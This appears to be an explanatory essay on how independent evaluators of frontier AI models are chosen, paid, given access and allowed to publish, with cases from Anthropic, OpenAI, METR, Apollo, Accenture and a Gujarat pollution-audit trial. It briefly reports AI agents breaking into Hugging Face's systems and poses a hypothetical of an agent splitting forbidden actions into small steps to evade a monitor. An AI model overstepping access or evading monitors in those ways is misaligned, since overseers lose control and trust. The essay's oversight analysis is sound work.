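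A backcheck, in which an outsider repeats tests from the developer's list, is the strongest of the checks because the developer has to be careful about every result, including the dull ones. It is also the most demanding, since the outsider must be able to repeat any test on the list, often at short notice. It can't detect a run that the developer left off the list, so it still depends on full reporting. A developer that published the best of five runs might pass a backcheck by luck, or blame a failure on chance.

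### Tests that are too dangerous to publish

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some of this material. A detailed question about making a pathogen more infectious, together with a good answer, could help someone do it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that secrecy may reduce this danger but also makes it harder for outsiders to verify the quality of evaluations and compare their findings.

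A developer can often remove the dangerous part and publish the rest. In a question about modifying a pathogen, for example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen's name, the characteristic to enhance and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the model had to produce a full protocol, not just recall a fact.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show sensitive details to a trusted outsider, as in the AAIMES Network's scheme, and include a statement from that outsider in the published report. A developer that does this doesn't lose marks under STREAM for leaving out hazardous details. The same arrangement could cover the methods a developer used to draw out a model's abilities, since those methods may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers.

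This is a good answer to the claim that dangerous tests can't be checked. Few people could judge a virology protocol even if they saw it, so a qualified inspector may do more good than publication. SecureBio, one such inspector, has tested several models for biological risks before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published the principles it follows. However, staff from SecureBio and METR helped write STREAM, and their organisations could gain work or influence if developers needed more outside statements.

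Such a statement could be as vague as the remark in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing was "consistent" with Anthropic's conclusion. A government institute would help readers far more by writing that it had read all 50 of the Heron 2 tasks, examined the logs of every run on Northmoor's list, repeated ten tasks it chose itself, and found two that Northmoor should have marked as solved. Readers could not use these details to attack a network, but they would know that the score should have been 19, one below the score that would cause a delay.

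## What makes an outside evaluator independent

Suppose Northmoor asks Quillon, instead of a government institute, to write that statement about Heron 2. Quillon knows enough about hacking to check the 50 tasks, but it has a $2 million contract to protect Northmoor's servers and wouldn't want to upset a customer. Cancelling the contract would help, but Northmoor could still decide which records Quillon sees, cut paragraphs from its report, or choose another evaluator next time.

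### Rules that evaluators have written for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators can also use it to tell readers what terms they worked under. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research lab Transluce promises to document its conditions this way when it reports on six weeks of work inside OpenAI.

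On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, about evaluators who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should refuse any payment or reward that depends on what they find, keep full editorial control, and publish the terms of their access along with their methods and findings. The signatories also want each developer to admit several evaluators, who could then report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. By October more than 200 researchers had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Reuters.

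METR is stricter about money. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR says on its website that it also takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It does accept significant free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This raises the same question as OpenAI's free credits for testers. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

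Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and recuses any employee with a financial interest in the company being evaluated.

| | Forum's letter | METR | Apollo Research |
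|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for the evaluation | Allowed unless it depends on the findings | None for risk assessments | Market rate, whatever the outcome |
| Other money from the developer | No other significant business | No funding, but free use of models | No separate grants or investments |
| Personal and ownership ties | No ownership or control by frontier developers | No donations from frontier developers' employees | Recusal of staff with a financial interest |

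Quillon received $400,000, plus $150,000 in credits, for its test, in addition to the server contract. The server contract would disqualify Quillon under the Forum's letter, and METR's policy would also forbid the $400,000. Apollo's published rules seem to allow all of it, because a contract to protect servers is neither a grant nor an investment. Two evaluators can both truthfully say they have a conflict of interest policy even if one refuses money that the other accepts.

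Because METR refuses payment, it has to find donors, who may have interests of their own. An evaluator without rich supporters may be unable to refuse payment. Apollo's policy is easier for a new organisation to copy, but even a fair fee can influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract.

The people who write these rules also have a stake in them. Conrad Stosz chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It makes sense to consult evaluators because they know which kinds of pressure matter, but they also have reasons to avoid a rule they would fail.

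### Ties that a declaration can miss

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks AEF-1 with a caricature. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests in it. The man gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up. He also worries that a critical report would end his chances of another evaluation, so he writes a favourable report.

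Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 would allow most of this. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also finds the standard too lenient about family and friends, and objects that an evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the tested company owns them, but it does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them.

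The Forum could close several of these gaps by adding questions to a form. An evaluator knows whether she worked for Northmoor last year, whether it has offered her a job, and whether her brother works there. Donors' investments are harder to disclose, since a charity that does evaluations may not know everything its donors own, but it could at least ask the largest ones and publish their answers.

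Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations covered by these rules clearly captured, but his criticisms of the wording don't establish that. A rule that doesn't forbid job offers would allow an evaluator to accept one, but someone would still have to find an evaluator who had. His earlier post is more relevant to actual influence because it traced links between the Forum's members and the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and people who move between the two. Those links still don't show that any particular finding was wrong.

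The hope of future access is the hardest problem he raises. Suppose that an evaluator who writes mild reports has a 90% chance of being invited back after each visit, and one who writes harsh reports has a 70% chance. If the chance is *p*, the expected number of further visits is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is nine for the mild evaluator and just over two for the harsh one. The harsh evaluator can notice this difference without any threat from the developer. No payment changes hands, so an auditor who inspected both organisations' accounts would find no evidence of the incentive.

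Even an evaluator who cares only about safety feels pressure to keep developers willing to invite outsiders, because each visit is a chance to find another danger. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, acknowledged this after investigating a serious incident at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after such incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings. Their admission is more useful to readers than a form with "none" under financial interests, but nobody outside can tell how much milder the report became.

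### What stricter audits would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes rules that would make AI evaluators more like financial auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a developer could not shop around for the most lenient one. There would also be cooling-off periods in both directions, so a Northmoor engineer would have to wait before auditing Northmoor, and an auditor would have to wait before joining it. The second wait would address the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story better than disclosure could, because it would make the offer much less appealing.

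Someone would have to enforce these rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that broke the rules would risk losing all its customers, a stronger deterrent than any penalty a voluntary group of evaluators can impose on a member.

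Brundage and colleagues also define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The first matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet perform an audit at the third or fourth level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

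These levels measure an auditor's access, which is separate from financial independence. A review of Heron 2 funded by a charity and carried out by people with no connection to Northmoor would still deserve little confidence if they saw only documents that Northmoor had selected. An auditor with full access but a large stake would have the opposite problem. Readers need to know both how independent the auditor was and how much the auditor saw.

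Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and their organisations might gain work if developers adopted its proposal. But the proposal would also subject these organisations to more supervision, and developers already submit their financial accounts to a similar system.

### Access comparable to an employee's

Outside evaluators have usually tested models by sending requests to the developer's computers and studying the answers. This can show them what a model can do, but very little about how the developer uses it internally. For example, they can't learn this way whether Northmoor reviews warnings about its own AI agents.

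*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mainly by researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, explains that evaluators would instead need access to infrastructure, such as monitoring systems, training environments and internal models; to staff, whom they can interview or message in the company's channels; and to documents, including incident reports and logs of what agents have done. The test of adequate access is whether the evaluator sees as much as an employee who assesses similar risks, or a senior researcher working on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

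Under this proposal, the developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should give the evaluator that reason. This matters because outsiders often don't know at the start what to ask for. For example, an evaluator who reads a puzzling log may then need to see the software that produced it.

The earliest engagements were much more limited. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine monitoring at OpenAI. Both could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

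METR and Redwood also spent six days at OpenAI that summer, investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last of three visits. If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first planned, they would have had to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence.

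The evaluators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An evaluator can therefore have the right to see a record but lack the time or staff to use it.

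*Embedded Assessments* recommends continuous access because AI capabilities are advancing so quickly. It also recommends extra investigations after serious incidents and lists unannounced visits as an option. If Northmoor knows that evaluators will come in the second week of June, it can review its neglected warnings the week before. An evaluator who is always in the building, or who can arrive without notice, is more likely to see how the company normally behaves.

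### Editing out secrets and editing out bad news

An evaluator with full access still has to report its findings to the public. *Embedded Assessments* describes four levels of public reporting: no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Stating only that a review took place can mislead people, who may assume it went well. A summary gives the conclusions, but readers need the detailed report to judge whether the evidence supports them.

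The GovAI-led researchers recommend a detailed report at least every three months, with the evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. The developer would see the report first and could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavorable. The evaluator would tell readers whether the cuts affected the report's conclusions, and the developer would publish a plan for responding.

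Suppose an evaluator finds that Northmoor's monitor misses 30% of forbidden actions when an agent divides them into small steps. Northmoor could fairly ask the evaluator to leave out how to divide them, since that would help an attacker, but this wouldn't justify leaving out the 30% figure. If publishing even that figure seemed dangerous, the evaluator could wait until Northmoor had fixed the monitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for "responsible disclosure periods", a term that in computer security usually means giving a company time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it.

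Other cases are harder because the evaluator's finding is itself the developer's secret. If a training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes, Northmoor may regard the method as its most valuable property, while the evaluator regards it as the cause of the danger. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. A narrow definition of sensitive information would help, but it offers little protection if the developer alone decides which sentences fit it.

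In their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers of the summary could not tell whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

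For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. Most of this is ordinary editing, and a developer may spot real errors. Changes of emphasis need more care, because a report can keep every fact and still make the worst one easy to miss.

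### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have strong reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. A new training method may take hundreds of people two years to develop, but an evaluator who has understood it could explain it to a rival in an afternoon, and the developer couldn't undo the disclosure. Evaluators can learn such secrets without stealing anything, since someone who works inside a company will overhear discussions and see plans unrelated to the assessment.

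The same evaluators work for several developers. METR has researchers inside Anthropic and plans to assess OpenAI's largest training run, so each company has to trust it with secrets that would be valuable to the other. Even a scrupulous evaluator may find it hard to advise one company without drawing on what they learned at the other.

Some of the information isn't the developer's to give away, because it may belong to customers or come from a lawyer's confidential advice. A detailed account of a company's defences could help spies steal a model, and a stolen model could do far more harm than a bad system card. Embedded evaluators may also uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits, and a court may order them to hand over their notes. Finally, the work takes up the time of engineers who could be fixing problems.

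Developers can also point out that they invited the evaluators. If every visit risks a leak, a careful company will allow fewer, and the public may learn less. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, agree that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential.

These reasons justify strict rules about what information leaves the company. Developers can vet evaluators, give them company devices, keep them away from unrelated work and forbid them to join a competitor for a time. That last rule protects the developer, but readers are protected by a different ban, on evaluators joining the developer itself. Either ban can be called a "cooling-off period", so an agreement should specify which one it means.

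Some security measures would also weaken the evaluation. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having employees observe the embedded teams. An observer can stop an evaluator from copying a secret file, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise her managers while being observed. They also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. If this applied to individuals, METR could send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, each organisation would depend on a single developer, and the few experienced ones could not compare companies.

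Secrecy is a much weaker reason for letting a developer approve an evaluator's conclusions than for letting it remove confidential details. Northmoor can protect its training method by cutting the description of it. It doesn't need a veto over the sentence "we think Northmoor's monitoring is inadequate", and such a veto would make the evaluator's approval worthless too.

### From the September pledges to the October talks

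In September 2026 both companies seemed to accept this. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation. The one-page accord did not specify how evaluators should work.

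The following month, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

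Anthropic replied that this description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship.

OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions.

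Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic's reply leaves open that some discussions fit the description, and the company's right to approve new firms' reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may well misunderstand how a model works, but Anthropic could correct the mistake with only a right to comment. OpenAI could give up approval of the full text and still control much of it through redaction, depending on what it counts as confidential. In the companies' favor, Reuters relied on unnamed people describing private talks, and companies often ask for more in a negotiation than they expect to get.

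Anthropic's next agreement was much closer to the September pledge. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported it on 16 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

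Anthropic also gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. These terms are close to what *Embedded Assessments* recommends, and better than those METR had accepted at OpenAI in the summer.

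METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the middle tier get less access but can publish without its approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If five of them reviewed a model and Anthropic refused permission to the one with the worst findings, the public would see four reassuring reports. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but readers of its system cards should find out an outside evaluator's tier before drawing conclusions from its silence.

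### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access |
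| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks without pay; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Work intended mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI offered its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

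Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, with partners he considered credible. But he concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's much stronger pledge.

OpenAI limits what its outside evaluators can see. Transluce, which has reason to present its agreement favorably, said its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees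 talk to one another (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. A trial period is a reasonable way to learn how to manage outsiders around sensitive systems, but Altman's pledge did not mention one, at least as Boise State Public Radio and Mowshowitz describe it.

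Mother Jones was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Readers can allow for that stake and check several of the terms it criticises, including OpenAI's approval of staff and limits on access, in the assessors' own announcements.

The publication rules are better than those from the summer. OpenAI can request redactions, but Transluce otherwise controls the text of its report and can disclose whether the redactions seriously affected its conclusions. It will also list every request for further access and OpenAI's answer. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly.

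Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. Internal models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, so this restriction covers the kind of model that outsiders have the most reason to worry about. The committee will learn what Transluce finds, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on it.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, treats Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations as an essential part of the agreement. Even when access is poor, this right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish areas where Apollo found nothing from areas it could not examine. But it doesn't make up for the missing evidence.

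Goodfire fits the description of an outside evaluator least well. Its findings go mainly to the researchers whose models it is helping to improve, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is true, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the possibility of another offer raises the same concern as the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story, and none of the rules in the Forum's letter mentions offers to buy an evaluator.

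### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer may know that a monitor stopped working for a week in May, or that a team ran a test twice but reported only one of the runs. An evaluator who reads only the documents the company supplies might never know to ask about such things.

OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

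OpenAI defended its programme for evaluators in a statement to NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried. The report does not give the company's reason for the dismissals. Korbak worked with evaluators, but that doesn't show he was dismissed for it, since companies dismiss people for many reasons they can't discuss publicly. Former employees may also resent the company that fired them, but Korbak's criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on why he left, and Transluce's description of its own access supports it.

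Other employees may hesitate to speak to evaluators after a colleague who worked with the evaluators leaves, whatever the reason. They also have grounds for caution in the agreements, which let Apollo talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to report a manager would then have to let the company know about the meeting in advance.

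Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that a question had gone unanswered, though they might not know what an employee had said.

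The Forum's signatories want protection from retaliation. In embedded evaluations, employees need that protection as much as evaluators do. A developer could let evaluators meet any employee in private, keep the employee's name out of the report, and promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest answer. It could still redact trade secrets from anything the evaluators later published.

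## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Under an arrangement called issuer pays, the party being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. The name comes from the bond market, where companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them. Northmoor could choose Quillon because it expects a mild report, even if it gives Quillon full access to Heron 2 and lets it publish whatever it finds.

### Why declaring the payment isn't enough

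Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities' safety. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that when one agency wouldn't give the top rating, AAA, a bank would go to another that would. Investors relied on these ratings, even for securities backed by risky subprime mortgages, and those securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

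Banks paid for ratings openly. But they paid for the accurate ones as well as the inflated ones, so knowing about the payment didn't help investors identify which to distrust.

Shopping for a rating can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, because a bank that tries three agencies has three chances of finding one that rates a risky security too highly by mistake. Reporting only the best of several test runs can mislead in the same way.

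The agencies also knew that a disappointed bank could take its next security elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues warn that when AI developers can shop around, evaluators have the same reason to be lenient, because they want repeat business.

Northmoor might talk to three security firms and hire Quillon because it seemed least likely to get past Northmoor's safeguards. Northmoor's form would truthfully list the $400,000 it paid Quillon, but readers would know nothing about the other two firms. A better form would require the company to list every evaluator it had approached and explain why it rejected the others.

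The rating agencies also made ordinary mistakes, such as underestimating how many borrowers could default at once. It is therefore impossible to tell from the crisis how much of the damage came from having issuers pay for their own ratings. An experiment in India provides clearer evidence.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires certain factories to have private auditors measure their air and water pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and sent a yearly report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

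The state's High Court had introduced this system, but the regulator didn't trust the reports enough to base strong sanctions on them, as Greenstone (2013) explains in a policy brief. Factories asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't using them, but the court refused.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year trial of a different system. According to J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, the sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

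Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so the plants no longer had any say in who audited them. The auditors received a fee fixed in advance from a central pool, and other people repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) reports that the researchers added a bonus for accuracy in the second year.

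Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. In about 29% of audits, they wrongly reported that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one. That would lower the rate from 29% to about 6%.

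Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on reports it could believe. The reduction is the more important result, because accurate reports are of little use if plants keep polluting.

While a single reading just below the limit is unremarkable, hundreds of them suggest that auditors are adjusting the numbers. Readers of system cards could look for the same pattern in scores near capability thresholds, but there are far fewer frontier models than factories in Gujarat, and their developers use different tests.

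In 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie says the regulator also adopted the predetermined fee. J-PAL and 3ie have reason to publicise a success they were involved in, but a change in official guidelines is easy to check.

### Which parts of the reform can be separated

Because the 233 plants got random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Only the accuracy bonus came later, so any improvement in the first year happened without it.

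A regulator or a developer could still change only who chooses the evaluator or only who pays it. If a government institute drew Northmoor's evaluator by lot and Northmoor paid a fixed fee, the company couldn't shop for a lenient one, but it could still offer the evaluator other work, such as a contract to protect its servers. If Northmoor chose the evaluator and a central fund paid, the evaluator would get the same fee whatever it found but would still want Northmoor to choose it again.

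Backchecks are the easiest part to add to existing arrangements, because Northmoor could keep choosing and paying Quillon while someone else repeated a random sample of Quillon's tests. Quillon would then have to weigh Northmoor's goodwill against the risk of exposure. This would work only if Quillon would lose something by being exposed, such as its accreditation.

The accuracy bonus depends on the backchecks, because someone has to know the right answer before an auditor can be rewarded for coming close to it. It differs from a bonus for finding problems. An evaluator paid $10,000 for every dangerous behaviour it reported would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as the hope of repeat business would give it a reason to understate it. Kalkar and colleagues reject both extra pay for finding more failures and pay that depends on a favourable result.

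### What may not carry over to AI

An instrument can measure the particles in a factory's smoke, and the law sets a limit for them. A backcheck can therefore show that an auditor's number was wrong. An evaluator who repeats the Heron 2 test can also check whether the model solved 17 tasks. But two honest experts may disagree about whether Northmoor's safeguards are good enough for a launch, so a differing second opinion wouldn't show that the first was dishonest.

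Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and they specialise. A lottery that assigned biologists to test for hacking would produce worse evaluations, even though the evaluators would be more independent. If only three organisations were qualified to test for hacking, each would expect to be assigned to Northmoor again within a few years, and Northmoor could try to stay on good terms with all three.

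The politics were unusual too. 3ie names Gujarat's history of court-supervised pollution regulation as a major factor in the reform's adoption. The plants in the trial were small and medium-sized, while a developer worth more than $1 trillion can afford to fight a regulator for years.

None of this makes the issuer-pays model safer for AI. If an evaluator's conclusions are harder to check than a pollution reading, leniency is harder to catch. The trial can't show how much improvement developers should expect from the same reforms.

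### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

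Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly but says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It had proposed this in a June policy framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

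When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged the conflict and said another arrangement would be better, which few companies do. It accepted the conflict because it considered the work too urgent to wait for a fund that didn't exist. But Accenture still has the same reason to keep its customer happy.

It also has a larger stake in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty reported that a new Claude model was dangerous, its colleagues at Accenture might have to explain the report to customers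 they had advised to buy Claude.

A pooled fund could take over paying the evaluation fee, but this conflict would remain because Accenture would still make money from helping businesses use Claude.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. The letter rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, a condition Accenture seems unlikely to meet. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic set out its own criteria in October, which require, among other things, that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

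Accenture has a better case under Anthropic's criteria. It is a large firm with many clients and could survive losing this one, while a small evaluator might have to close. But a firm that could survive losing a client may still badly want to keep it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had many clients besides the energy company Enron, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

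The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban on evaluators selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. That ban might not cover Accenture's main conflict of interest, which comes from selling Claude-based services to other businesses. A ban on significant joint business between evaluators and developers would cover it.

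If Anthropic and Accenture keep both relationships, they could at least publish how much each is worth. They could also put Faculty's evaluators under managers whose pay doesn't depend on Claude. Readers would still have to decide whether that separation was enough.

### METR's free evaluations

METR avoids the payment problem by working without a fee. For example, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary and that METR approved the final text. The assessment covered whether the model could speed up AI research, but METR stated that it did not cover the model's alignment.

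Before METR's researchers moved into Anthropic's offices, the two organisations had discussed a trial that METR would fund. METR's donors thus pay for work that Anthropic, which has billions in revenue, would otherwise pay for. This keeps Anthropic from using money to influence METR, but it also limits the amount of scrutiny to what donors are willing to fund.

Anthropic still decides whether to let METR in at all. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Even when a developer doesn't pay its evaluator, it can still choose one it prefers.

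Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, but this does not fully address the criticism, because a person can share friends, former colleagues or donors with a company without taking its money.

Miles Brundage, who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Dreksler and others, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes audits of frontier developers but doesn't conduct them. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million goal (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI and could gain business if audits became common.

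AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, except executives. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but some probably own shares in the companies they want audited. METR refuses donations from people who work for frontier developers.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism of nonprofit evaluators

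In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that refusing developers' money doesn't make an evaluator independent. He examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same people and donors behind many of them. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

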